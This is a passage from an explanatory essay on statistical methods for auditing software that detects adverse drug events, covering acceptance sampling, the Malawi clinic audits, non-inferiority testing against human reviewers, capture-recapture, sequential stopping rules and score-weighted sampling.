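| 4 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 47% |
| 13 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 23 | 5.2% | 5% |

A workflow in which 2% of negative results are wrong comfortably meets the target, but it would fail the check about half the time. The laboratory would then launch an investigation roughly once a year even though its workflow met its own standard. Experts would have to review about 200 of the 444 cases for such a workflow to pass 95% of the time with the same protection against a 5% rate. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how burdensome an unnecessary investigation is. If a second review takes as long as the old manual analysis, which averaged 10.5 minutes, 84 reviews take about 15 hours and 200 take 35.

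In the first cycle, three senior staff who had not worked on the original results reviewed the 84 cases and found one false negative, and the cycle passed. The best estimate from that sample is about five false negatives among 444 negative cases, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 22.

The abnormal cells in that single missed case lacked CD5, a marker usually present in this leukaemia and in the cases used to train the network. Over the same six months, technologists had corrected 13 cases that the network alone would have missed, and five of those also lacked CD5. The workflow therefore seems weak on cases without CD5, and the laboratory could check these separately instead of waiting for a few to turn up in a random sample.

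A target of 95% correct negatives makes sense for this laboratory because about half its cases are positive. Even with 22 false negatives in six months, the workflow would have found about 95% of the positive cases. At the safety centre, even software that flagged nothing would meet the same target.

### Two thresholds in Malawi

Celgene's plan limits the risk of failing a good service, while the laboratory's plan limits the risk of passing a bad workflow. To control both risks, an auditor has to choose one error rate that should usually pass and a higher one that should usually fail.

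Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012) applied pass-or-fail sampling to HIV clinic records in *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*. Supervisors visited every clinic each quarter and compared each patient's treatment card with the clinic's register, which would have taken more than 350 hours per quarter across the country. The team tested whether supervisors could check a sample first and do the full comparison only where the sample looked bad. Public-health workers call this method lot quality assurance sampling, which is acceptance sampling applied to clinics instead of batches.

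The health ministry considered a clinic's records good if at least 95% of the cards agreed with the register (at most 5% errors), and accepted a 10% risk of failing a clinic with good records. It considered records poor if 85% or fewer agreed (at least 15% errors), and accepted a 5% risk of passing a clinic with poor records.

Using the binomial formula, the auditor increases the sample size until some number of permitted errors satisfies both conditions. The smallest sample that met them was 76 cards, with a decision rule of 7, meaning that a clinic passes with six discrepancies or fewer. Both risks are then within their limits, since a clinic with 5% errors fails 8.6% of the time and one with 15% errors passes 5.0% of the time.

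A clinic whose error rate falls between the thresholds may pass or fail. For example, a clinic with 10% errors passes 35% of the time. The ministry chose to accept unreliable decisions about such clinics. An auditor should set the thresholds so that a wrong decision about a case between them does little harm.

The team tried the plan at 19 clinics where supervisors were also doing the full comparison, so they could see whether the sample produced the right result. At three clinics with fewer than 76 patients, they used the full review. All 16 clinics with good records passed, the one with poor records failed, and one of the two in between failed. Checking would have taken about 8 hours instead of 28.5.

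The national figures improved little, however. The registers undercounted patients who had stopped coming by 5.6% without any checking and by 5.8% after full reviews at the two clinics that failed. Errors at clinics that pass stay in the data, and a large clinic with a low error rate can contribute more errors than a small clinic with a high rate. The team also tested a stricter rule that allowed only two discrepancies in 76 cards. One more clinic failed, checking time rose to about 13 hours, and the undercount dropped to 2.8%.

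In Malawi, both the card and the register were wrong for 58% of the 210 errors in patients' recorded outcomes, often because nobody had updated either one after a patient stopped coming. Checking only that the two matched could miss such errors, much as a comparison with faulty labels could at Celgene.

Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues recommended that supervisors sample only the older records at larger public clinics. They advised full review at clinics with fewer than 500 patients, where it was quick and error rates were often higher. They also advised it for all patients who had started treatment in the latest quarter, because 15% of those patients had errors in their registration data. A safety centre could similarly read every report from a new source or in a language the software has rarely processed, and sample the rest.

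### A plan for the centre's missed events

The same method works for missed events once the centre expresses its thresholds as recall. Suppose its staff have read all the flagged reports and found 1,800 true events. They want software with 95% recall to pass 95% of the time and software with 80% recall to pass 5% of the time. At 95% recall, the software would have missed about 95 events among the 97,500 unflagged reports, a rate of 0.10%. At 80% recall, it would have missed 450, or 0.46%.

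Reading about 2,000 unflagged reports and allowing up to four missed events satisfies both conditions. A plan that allows no missed events can give the same protection against accepting software with 80% recall using only 648 reports, but it rejects good software much more often.

| True recall | Chance of passing: 648 reports, no misses | Chance of passing: 2,000 reports, up to 4 misses |
|---|---|---|
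| 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 85% | 12% | 22% |
| 90% | 26% | 61% |
| 95% | 53% | 95% |
| 98% | 78% | over 99% |

At ten minutes per report, the smaller sample takes 108 hours to review and the larger one 333. Software with 95% recall has a 47% chance of failing with the smaller sample and a 5% chance with the larger one. The extra 225 hours are probably justified if failure means months of redevelopment, but not if it only means reading another sample before making a decision. In that case, the centre should fix the size of the second sample and the limit for both samples combined in advance. The standard tables contain double sampling plans of this kind, which usually require fewer reviews on average than a single sample with similar risks.

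The centre's actual software has a recall of 90%, between the two thresholds, and passes the 2,000-report test 61% of the time. For a firmer decision, the centre could raise the lower threshold to 85%, but it would then have to read about 4,050 reports and allow up to seven misses.

These chances assume that a second reader confirms each apparent miss before it counts towards the limit of four. Without that check, a single reader could wrongly report enough misses to make even perfect software fail.

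## AstraZeneca: running the classifier beside the human team

The pass marks in those sampling plans came from industry convention or from what a ministry or laboratory considered acceptable. The drug company AstraZeneca instead compared its software with the people already doing the job. Drug companies monitor the medical literature for evidence of harm from their products, and at AstraZeneca people sorted thousands of articles by hand to decide which ones needed a safety review. *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a classifier could do the sorting.

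### A test on new articles

The model and the human teams worked in parallel under real conditions. The test was prospective, meaning it used articles that arrived after training, so the model could not have learned from them. The main measure was recall, because the team considered a missed safety signal (evidence of a possible new harm) the biggest risk. The team also considered the task fairly low-risk, since few signals come from the literature.

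The model's recall was comparable to the human teams' and stayed consistent from training through testing. AstraZeneca accepted the model only for products where the team had shown non-inferiority, which means a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The abstract gives no recall figures, margin, number of articles or duration, and does not describe how the team set the reference standard or settled disagreements. AstraZeneca funded the study and employed everyone who wrote it.

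A small study will often find no significant difference even if the model is much worse, so showing non-inferiority is harder. But testing each product separately gives a bad model more chances to pass by mistake. If the model were just bad enough that it should fail on all 20 products, and each test had a 5% chance of passing it by mistake, it would pass on at least one product 64% of the time. The paper cites a guide to Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each of the 20 tests.

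The paper also cites a review of the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Staff who know they are being compared with a model may read more carefully than usual, which would raise the standard the model has to meet.

The study is several years old. It cites RoBERTa and Longformer, language models from 2019 and 2020, so its classifier is probably from that generation.

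### Four groups of events

Suppose the safety centre tries a new model on 10,000 of its reports, 200 of which contain the event, though nobody knows that number. Staff read all 10,000 as usual, without seeing the model's answers. After experts remove the false alarms, the staff have found 180 events and the model 190, including 171 that both found.

| | Found by people | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
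| Found by the model | 171 | 19 |
| Missed by the model | 9 | Unknown |

The human reading adds no work, because staff would have done it anyway. Experts read only the reports where people and the model disagree. If the model wrongly flags 0.7% of event-free reports and people wrongly flag 1%, there will be about 195 disagreements, made up of 28 real events that either people or the model missed and about 167 false alarms. Settling these at ten minutes each takes 32 hours, while a second reading of all 10,000 reports would take 1,667 hours. The experts should not know which answer came from the model.

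These disagreements are enough to compare the model with people. The model found 190 events for every 180 that people found, about 6% more, and this ratio stays the same however many events both missed. If b events are found only by the model, c only by people, and N is the total, the difference in recall is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

With b = 19, c = 9 and N = 200, the model's recall is 5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound on this difference is 0.7 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin.

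For a product with 20 events, the same proportions would put the lower bound about 9 points below people's recall. The model would fail a test with a 5-point margin, even though it is just as good on this product. A company that tests each product separately will therefore tend to keep people on products with few events. This is cautious, but failing the test on such a product is weak evidence that the model performs badly.

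Experts who read only the disagreements cannot tell how many events both the human team and the model missed, because they never see the roughly 9,630 reports that neither marked. All the totals below fit the same observed counts.

| Events missed by both | Total events | Model's recall | People's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 204 | 93% | 88% |
| 20 | 219 | 87% | 82% |
| 50 | 249 | 76% | 72% |

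In every row, the model does better than people. In the last row, both miss about a quarter of the events.

### Estimating the misses they share

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists developed it to count wildlife. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the population. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, discuss using the method to judge how complete a literature search is.

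At the safety centre, the events that people found are the first catch and those that the model found are the second. The model found 171 of people's 180 events, or 95%. If it also found 95% of all events, its 190 must be 95% of the total. With n₁ and n₂ as the numbers each side found and m as the number both found, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂/m = 180 × 190 / 171 = 200.

People and the model together found 199 different events, so the estimate implies that both missed one.

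The experts have to remove false alarms before this calculation, because a false alarm looks like an event that only the people or only the model found. If the centre had left them in, the counts would have been 278 for people, 260 for the model and about 172 for both, giving an estimated total of around 420.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the model is as likely to find an event that people missed as one that they found. This is doubtful for adverse-event reports, because vague narratives are hard for both people and software. In the earlier seizure example, the software found 97.5% of the plainly worded events but only 60% of the others, which made up a fifth of the total. If people and the new model both perform the same way here, each finds 180 of the 200 events. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, they will both find about 166.5 of the same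 events on average, and the estimated total will be about 195 rather than 200.

That total is only 3% too low, but it implies that about one event was missed by both people and the model, when the true number is between six and seven. It also makes each side's recall appear to be 92.5% instead of 90%. If people and the model were good at different kinds of report, the estimated total would be too high instead.

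A randomised trial of abstract screening gives a rough idea of how often people miss the same studies. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. One reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two reviewers together missed 3%. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would both overlook about 1.8%. The gap is small and could be due to chance, but it is consistent with some abstracts being hard for everyone. The overlap might be even greater between people and a model trained on human decisions.

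The usual standard error for the centre's estimate of 200 is about one event, but it covers only chance variation and assumes that the classifier and the human team miss events independently. To check for shared misses, the centre needs a random sample of the reports that neither side marked, like the sample of unflagged suicide narratives. To rule out 20 shared misses with 95% confidence, it would have to read about 1,340 of these reports and find no events.

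### When the human baseline is low

QIAGEN, a diagnostics company, later compared software with a manual search for articles about its tuberculosis test. Reniewicz, Alagna and colleagues (2026), in *Post-market surveillance for literature on QuantiFERON TB Gold Plus*, report that the software found 661 relevant articles from 2024 and the manual search found 106, with 103 found by both. The three articles that only the manual search found had faulty PubMed entries, with no abstract or link to the full text. The team also reports that 561 articles were found only by the software, which would make the software's total 664 instead of 661.

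Capture-recapture estimates that there are about 680 relevant articles, including 16 that both searches missed. But both searches used only PubMed and PubMed Central, so neither could find articles indexed only elsewhere. The team acknowledges that absolute recall is unknown.

By this estimate, the manual search found only about 16% of the relevant articles, and much worse software could have matched it. People never saw most of the articles the software retrieved, because the manual search started from a keyword query and the software used its own search method. The 16% therefore doesn't measure how often people recognise a relevant article when they read it. To compare judgement, a company would need to give people and the model the same articles.

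The additional articles also had little safety value. Reading all 561 took about 140 hours at the reported 15 minutes per full text, and none revealed a new risk.

GSK, another drug company, tested a commercial large language model on 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues report in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* that the model identified reportable adverse events with 100% accuracy. Only 25 abstracts contained one, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is 89%. The specialist's decisions were the reference standard, so the test could not show whether the model was better than the specialist. Any event that the model found and the specialist missed would initially have counted as a false alarm.

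Evidence on newer models for this task is still limited. Kim and colleagues identified only four core studies of large language models for screening safety literature or retrieving safety documents. One of these, *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found good results overall but large differences between models and between instructions.

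### Is it enough to match people?

The best argument for judging a model against human performance is that the alternative is usually a person, who also misses events. If the centre demanded 99% recall, it would reject the new model, which finds 95% of events, and keep staff who find 90%. Across the 2,000 events in its whole file, it would miss about 100 more than it would with the model. CIOMS recommends considering human performance when setting acceptance criteria, and adding manual steps if the software cannot match it.

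With a fixed target, the standard for a system doesn't drop when human reviewers perform poorly. *Validation and Transparency in AI systems for pharmacovigilance* (Ohana, 2021) describes a literature-monitoring system that developers tuned to a target recall of 99% on articles suspected of describing an adverse event. It still filtered out 55% of irrelevant articles on average. But showing that a system meets such a target takes much more work than showing that it matches people, because an auditor must estimate how many events the system missed, including those that people also missed.

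A non-inferiority margin can also let recall decline over time. If the centre allows a 5-point loss and replaces its software three times, each time comparing the new version only with the previous one, recall could fall from 90% to 75% without any version failing. Once staff no longer read every report, the centre has no current human result to compare with. It can limit the decline by keeping an expert-labelled test set and setting a minimum recall for every version.

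The result also depends on how the centre uses the model. If the model replaces people, the centre finds 19 events that people missed but misses 9 that they found. If people read only the reports that the model flags, they may still miss the events they missed before. The centre would then find only the 171 events that both can find, a recall of 85.5%, which is lower than people achieve alone. People might do better when a larger share of the reports they read contain the event, so the centre should test the whole process. CIOMS cites AstraZeneca's study as an example of testing whether software and people together do better than a fully manual process.

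The most serious objection is that two methods with the same recall can fail in different ways. Suppose a new harm appears in five reports that all use the same unusual wording. If people find each report 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will miss all five only once in 100,000. A model with 95% recall overall could miss all five every time if it does not recognise the wording. It would also make the same mistake at every site that uses it.

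People make systematic mistakes too, especially if they follow the same guideline or have the same training. A model's consistency can also be an advantage, because developers can correct a recurring error once they find it, while people will keep making slips when they are tired. But recurring errors are harder to find after the parallel run ends.

The centre should therefore examine the nine events that only people found. If these are spread across products, languages and kinds of report, replacing people with the model is probably worthwhile. If seven of the nine are consumer reports from one country, the centre should keep human readers for that group, much as AstraZeneca limited its model to the products for which it had passed testing.

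## Chart review in waves: deciding during the review when to stop

In most of the audits described so far, the auditors fixed the sample size before the experts began to read, which can waste the experts' time. If an auditor plans to read 500 flagged reports and finds only 40 true events in the first 100, the other 400 are very unlikely to bring the software's precision up to a required 75%. The auditor could instead read in batches and check after each one whether the result is already clear. However, every extra check is another chance to be misled by a lucky or unlucky run of reports.

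*Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling for Efficient Chart Validation* (Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang, 2026) tested this approach on patient charts. Researchers who study drug safety in insurance claims often use a rule based on diagnosis codes to find patients with an outcome. Experts then read some of those patients' charts to see how often the rule is right. The safety centre has the same task with its flagged reports.

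This study simulated the experts' chart reviews. The team took 6,936 real frailty scores from people with liver disease enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and used them only to divide the patients into five groups. They treated every patient as flagged, and a computer generated the experts' verdicts at random to match a chosen precision. Simulating the verdicts meant that the team knew the right answer and could repeat each review 100 times. However, the simulation did not account for disagreement between experts, fatigue or incomplete charts.

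### One batch at a time

Before the review, the auditor sets a precision threshold (75% in most of the simulations) and a batch size (100). The auditor draws the first batch from the flagged charts, and experts label each flag as right or wrong. The auditor then calculates a 95% interval for precision from all the labels so far.

If the whole interval is above 75%, the review stops for success. If the whole interval is below 75%, it stops for futility, because more reading is unlikely to change a bad result. Otherwise, the auditor draws another batch. If the charts run out first, the review ends without a formal decision.

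Suppose the safety centre tries this on its 2,500 flagged reports and the experts confirm 72 of the first 100. The Wilson interval, 62.5% to 79.9%, includes 75%, so the experts review a second batch.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the true precision is exactly 75%, so any interval wholly above or below the threshold is wrong. After the first batch of 100 reports, an ordinary 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the threshold. After the second batch, the interval for all 200 reports also has about a 5% chance of missing it. The two intervals share 100 reports, so they often miss together, and the chance that at least one misses is about 8% instead of 10%. That chance keeps growing with further batches.

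| Looks at the results | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

These figures use the normal approximation and assume far more flagged reports than the experts will read. In about half of the mistaken stops, the auditor approves the software. So if the true precision were just below 75%, an auditor who checked the results 20 times would wrongly approve the software about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an auditor who checked once.

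Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated an extreme case of repeated checking, recalculating a 95% interval after every observation from the 100th to the 4,000th. With a true share of 70%, the interval excluded the true value at some point in 43% of 10,000 runs. In 12% of the runs, two of the intervals did not overlap. Using 99.5% intervals reduced the share of runs with a miss to about 8%, still above 5%.

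Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) cites work on it from 1969, but notes that people still often monitor results continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample.

### Lai's band and the Bayesian interval

Hahn and colleagues compared two kinds of interval. One comes from Lai (1976), in *On Confidence Sequences*, who constructed intervals that contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously, with a stated probability. Suppose the experts have confirmed s of k reports, and let b(k, p, s) be the binomial probability of that result if the true precision is p. The ends of Lai's band are the two solutions for p of

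(k + 1) b(k, p, s) = α,

where α is the permitted chance of error over the whole review, here 0.05.

The other is a Bayesian credible interval with a flat prior, which treats every precision as equally plausible at the start. After s confirmations in k reports, the plausibility of each precision follows a curve called the Beta(1 + s, 1 + k − s) distribution. The 95% credible interval cuts off 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end.

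| | Bayesian interval | Lai's band |
|---|---|---|
| Interval if experts confirm 72 of the first 100 | 62.5% to 79.9% | 56.4% to 84.7% |
| First batch stops for success at | 84 or more confirmed | 89 or more confirmed |
| First batch stops for futility at | 66 or fewer confirmed | 60 or fewer confirmed |
| Reports needed to rule out 75% if the confirmed share stays at 72% | About 800 | About 2,900 |

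Both methods use the same curve, because (k + 1) b(k, p, s) is the height of the Beta curve at p. Lai's band includes every value of p where that height is at least 0.05. After 72 confirmations in 100, the curve peaks at about 9 and is still above 1 at the ends of the Bayesian interval, so Lai's band extends much further into the tails. It leaves out only about 0.1% of the area under the curve, compared with 5% for the Bayesian interval.

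Pace and Salvan explain why this extra width protects against repeated looks. For each candidate precision p, the band depends on a ratio: the probability of the results so far, averaged over all precisions from 0 to 1, divided by their probability if the precision is p. At the true precision, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Lai's band drops a value only when its ratio exceeds 20, so the chance that it ever drops the true precision is at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the band after every report.

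The Bayesian interval is narrower because it lacks this protection. For the batch above, it matches the ordinary Wilson interval to a tenth of a percentage point, so the risks in the table of repeated looks apply to it as well. Hahn and colleagues write that the Bayesian method needs no "alpha spending", which means dividing the permitted error among the looks. That is correct in a limited sense. If the precision of the programs that auditors test were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, at most 2.5% of the programs that passed would have a true precision below the threshold, however often the auditors looked.

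The performance of real programs is not spread evenly, because developers usually submit software they think is near or above the required level. Mistaken stops are most common near that level. An auditor who has to defend the result to a regulator needs to know the chance of approving software that falls slightly below it, and the Bayesian interval does not limit that chance to 2.5% when the results are checked several times during the review.

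An auditor who plans only a few looks can use narrower intervals than Lai's band. For five equally spaced looks, 98.4% intervals keep the overall chance of error at about 5%, a correction the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977. For the centre's first batch, the 98.4% Wilson interval is 60% to 81%. This works only if the auditor fixes the number of looks beforehand.

### How long the simulated reviews took

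The difference in width greatly affected the amount of reading. The table gives the average number of batches with simple random sampling, from the study's preprint, *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025).

| True precision | Bayesian interval | Lai's band |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 8.9 |

Very poor software fails after one batch with either method. When the software's precision is five percentage points from the threshold, the Bayesian interval needs around 350 to 380 charts and Lai's band needs around 900 to 1,000. A fixed sample would need about 1,270 charts to pass software with 80% precision 99% of the time, with a 2.5% risk of passing software with 75% precision. Lai's band therefore saves some reading on average and keeps its guarantee.

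Rounded to the nearest tenth, 100.0% of runs in this part of the study stopped on the correct side of the threshold. This is weaker support for the Bayesian interval than it seems, because none of the simulations with the single 75% threshold set the true precision at or just below 75%, where repeated looks at the data do the most harm. With batches of 100, software whose true precision is five percentage points from the threshold rarely produces a result extreme enough to stop the review on the wrong side.

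Hahn and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval, with batches small enough to allow about 20 to 50 updates, because more frequent updates tend to allow earlier stopping. For software near the threshold, they also allow more mistaken stops. I would be comfortable with the recommendation only where a wrong approval does little harm or the

 software is clearly far from the threshold. The centre's software, with a true precision of 72%, is close to it. Even the Bayesian interval would need about eight batches to rule out 75%. With Lai's band, the experts would probably read all 2,500 flagged reports first, and by then the centre would know their precision without any interval.

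Early stopping also distorts the estimate. A program with 80% precision has about a one in five chance of passing on the first batch, which requires the experts to confirm at least 84 of the 100 reports. Every review that passes the program on the first batch therefore overstates its precision by at least four points. An auditor who mainly wants a good estimate can instead stop when the interval is narrow enough. Hahn and colleagues also tried this rule, with a limit of 5 points on the total width. It distorts the estimate much less because the width depends mostly on how many reports the experts have read and only slightly on what they found.

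A team that reviews in batches can't know in advance how many hours to budget. Hahn and colleagues tried to predict the remaining work by simulating the rest of the review with the precision observed so far. In their example, which took about 40 batches, the predictions were too low by a factor of two on average.

### Neyman allocation

An auditor can also try to save reading by choosing which reports go into each batch. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the sample among groups in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. If group g has N_g reports and a standard deviation of σ_g, its share of the sample is

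N_g σ_g / Σ N_h σ_h,

where the sum runs over all groups. For yes-or-no verdicts, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's precision. A group in which nearly every flag is right needs little reading, because one more report would probably just be another correct flag.

Suppose health professionals wrote 1,500 of the centre's flagged reports, with a precision of 90%, and consumers wrote the other 1,000, with a precision of 45%. The standard deviations are 0.30 and about 0.50, and multiplying each by its group's size gives 450 and about 497. Under Neyman allocation, each batch of 100 has about 47 professional and 53 consumer reports, compared with 60 and 40 under a proportional split. The auditor then has to weight the two groups by their real sizes to estimate overall precision.

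The benefit is modest even with such different groups. With 100 reports, the standard error is 4.5 points for simple random sampling, 3.9 for the proportional split and 3.8 for Neyman allocation. If the two precisions were 75% and 67.5%, all three methods would give a standard error of about 4.5 points. For precisions between 20% and 80%, the standard deviation only ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, so groups usually differ too little for Neyman allocation to help much.

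The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations at the start, either. Shepherd, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-wave Validation Sampling*, faced a similar problem when they checked health records for a study of how weight gain in pregnancy relates to childhood obesity and asthma. The best sample depended on quantities they didn't know, so they used a first wave to learn about them. Hahn and colleagues update the allocation after every batch. They also take at least ten charts from each group, because a group whose first few verdicts all agreed would otherwise have an estimated standard deviation of zero and might never be sampled again.

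In the simulations, the benefit depended on how much precision differed between the frailty groups. The table shows the average number of batches with the Bayesian interval when overall precision was set at 80%.

| Standard deviation of precision across groups | Random sampling | Neyman allocation | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 points | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
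| 10 points | 8.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 15 points | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 points | 5.4 | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Neyman allocation was faster than random sampling when the groups differed slightly or moderately, and slower when they differed a lot. Hahn and colleagues describe it as well suited to strong differences, but the preprint's results suggest the opposite. Many of the differences in speed could be due to chance, since each average comes from only 100 runs.

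Two technical choices may have made Neyman allocation look less effective than it is. Both interval formulas use only the number of charts read and the number confirmed, so a better allocation could make the estimate more accurate without narrowing the interval. The team also measured spread by the median absolute deviation. For verdicts coded as 0 and 1, this measure is zero whenever more than half of the verdicts agree, which would give Neyman's formula little basis for allocating charts. The simulations are therefore a weak test of Neyman allocation, but the team's preference for random sampling is reasonable because random sampling is simpler and the possible gain from Neyman allocation is small.

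The results are more concerning in the simulations with large differences between groups. With random sampling, about 30% of runs stopped for futility, although precision was supposed to be 80%. This also happened with Lai's band, which should wrongly stop for futility in at most 5% of runs. Hahn and colleagues attribute these stops to greater variability. Lai's band cannot fail that often if the charts are a random sample with 80% precision, so either the true precision varied between runs or the reweighting of the samples distorted the counts.

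### A review with real charts

Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, used the method with human reviewers in an FDA-funded project. They tested a rule that searches insurance claims for diagnosis codes suggesting intentional self-harm. The study population was 62,129 adults with obesity treated at a Massachusetts hospital group. Two medically trained reviewers agreed on all 30 practice charts and then worked separately. Each batch had five flagged and five unflagged patients, and the threshold for precision was again 75%.

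The review met the stopping rule for futility after 12 batches, or 120 charts. Estimated precision was 60%, with a Bayesian interval from 47% to 72%. To check the decision, the team read all 530 charts, and the final estimate was 63%, with an interval from 58% to 69%. Stopping early would have led to the same conclusion with 410 fewer charts to read, saving about 48 hours at the median of 7 minutes per chart. Wang and colleagues expect smaller savings when a detection rule's precision is close to the threshold.

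The reviewers had learned much less about missed cases by then. When the rule said to stop, estimated recall was 93%, but its interval ran from 21% to 94%. After they had reviewed all 530 charts, the estimate was 82%, with an interval from 49% to 92%. Most of the drop came from the only miss they found among the 265 unflagged charts in the full sample, because each of those charts represented about 54 patients.

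The team sampled unflagged charts only from patients whose notes contained a term related to suicide or self-harm. Nobody read the charts of the 47,308 patients with neither a code nor such a term. Even the final figure therefore depends on the assumption that none of them had harmed themselves, apart from those whose death records listed suicide.

The simulations by Hahn and colleagues include only flagged patients, so they don't cover missed events. A safety centre that stops reading flagged reports once precision is clear still has to decide how many unflagged reports to read. It could review those in batches too, but this would save no reading if the software is good. In the earlier example, a fixed sample of 1,460 unflagged reports without a miss was enough to support a recall of 90%. An auditor who checked after every batch would need about 1,800 reports without a miss using the Bayesian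 interval, and about 5,700 using Lai's band. Batches would save time mainly when the software is bad, because several misses would turn up early and the experts could stop.

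## Using the classifier's scores and a second model to save human review

A trained classifier's score shows how close each report came to the threshold, so an auditor could read more of the unflagged reports where a miss seems likely, instead of choosing at random. The auditor could also have a language model label far more reports than people can read, and have people check some of its labels.

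Two proposals from 2026 give an idea of the savings. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to audit language models' answers to exam questions. Neither comes from drug safety, and there seems to be no published test of either approach on adverse-event reports. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to a related method, mentions uses in research on obesity, multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease but none on adverse-event reports, though its list is not meant to be complete. The figures for the safety centre below are therefore only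 calculations.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Suppose 4,500 of the centre's 97,500 unflagged reports have scores just below the threshold and contain 180 of the 200 missed events. The other 93,000 have low scores and contain the remaining 20. The miss rate is 4% near the threshold and about 0.02% among the low scores. If the auditor reads 300 reports from each group, they will find on average 12 misses near the threshold and 0.06 among the low scores.

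A plain average over these 600 reports would give a miss rate of 2%, or about 1,960 missed events in the file, which is nearly ten times the true number. This is because near-threshold reports make up half of the sample but less than 5% of the unflagged reports.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each report's count by its chance of selection. Near-threshold reports had a 1 in 15 chance (300 of 4,500), so each counts 15 times, while low-score reports had a 1 in 310 chance, so each counts 310 times. The 12 near-threshold misses then count as 180 and the 0.06 low-score misses as 20, which gives the true total of 200.

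This works for any set of probabilities. Let π_i be the chance that the auditor selects report i, and let y_i be 1 if the report contains the event and 0 if it does not. The estimated total is the sum of y_i/π_i over the selected reports. Report i adds y_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds

π_i × y_i/π_i = y_i,

and the average of the whole sum is the true number of events. The auditor has to know every π_i, and none of them can be zero, because no weight can make up for reports that the auditor could never have selected.

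*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act (2023)* proposes this kind of sampling for online platforms that report their recall, and points out that a bad classifier makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it. With a good classifier, the gain in efficiency can be large. In a test described in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons (2025)*, the team used a model that finds paragraphs about wages, drew 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the range of scores, and weighted the results. The estimated recall averaged 95%, as it did with random sampling, but its spread was 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.4. If those are standard deviations from samples of equal size, random sampling would have needed about six times as many labels to match the smaller spread.

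An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the samples an auditor might draw, but the auditor draws only one, and hardly any single sample gives a good idea of how many events are hidden among the low scores. At the centre, 94% of samples with 300 low-score reports would contain no low-score misses, and the estimate would then be around 180. In most of the other samples, a single low-score miss would raise the estimate by 310, to about 490.

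### How strongly to favour high scores

Pinterest has no groups. Each item j gets its own weight,

w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is the number of times users saw the item that day and s_j is a risk score from the company's safety models. The chance of drawing the item is its share of the total weight. The exponent ν controls how strongly the sample favours widely seen items, and γ controls how strongly it favours high scores. The small number ε keeps every item's chance above zero. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. A safety centre has no view counts, so it could set ν to 0 and use only the scores.

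Pinterest has run this system daily for more than a year. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high when they used the scores as when they sampled by views alone. The company keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

The team also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Setting γ to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would need roughly 3.4 times as many labels to match it. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-score items had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

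A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

(Σa)² / Σa²,

where each a is the weight of one sampled item. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of items. At γ = 4, the 10,000 items were worth only about 100. For the centre's sample of 300 reports from each group, with weights of 15 and 310, the 600 readings are worth about 330. This measure alone would make the sample look worse than a random one, even though it finds ten times as many misses. Pinterest therefore monitors the number of violations found as well.

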